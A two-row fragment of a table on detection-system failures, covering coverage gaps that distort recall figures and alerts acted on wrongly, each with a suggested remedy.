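| Gap in coverage | Missed events have no score, because the detector never received them | Extend coverage, and count these misses when reporting recall |
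| Mishandled alert | The records contain the right decision, but someone acted on an earlier message or never saw it | Send alerts to fewer people, and make cancellations impossible to overlook |
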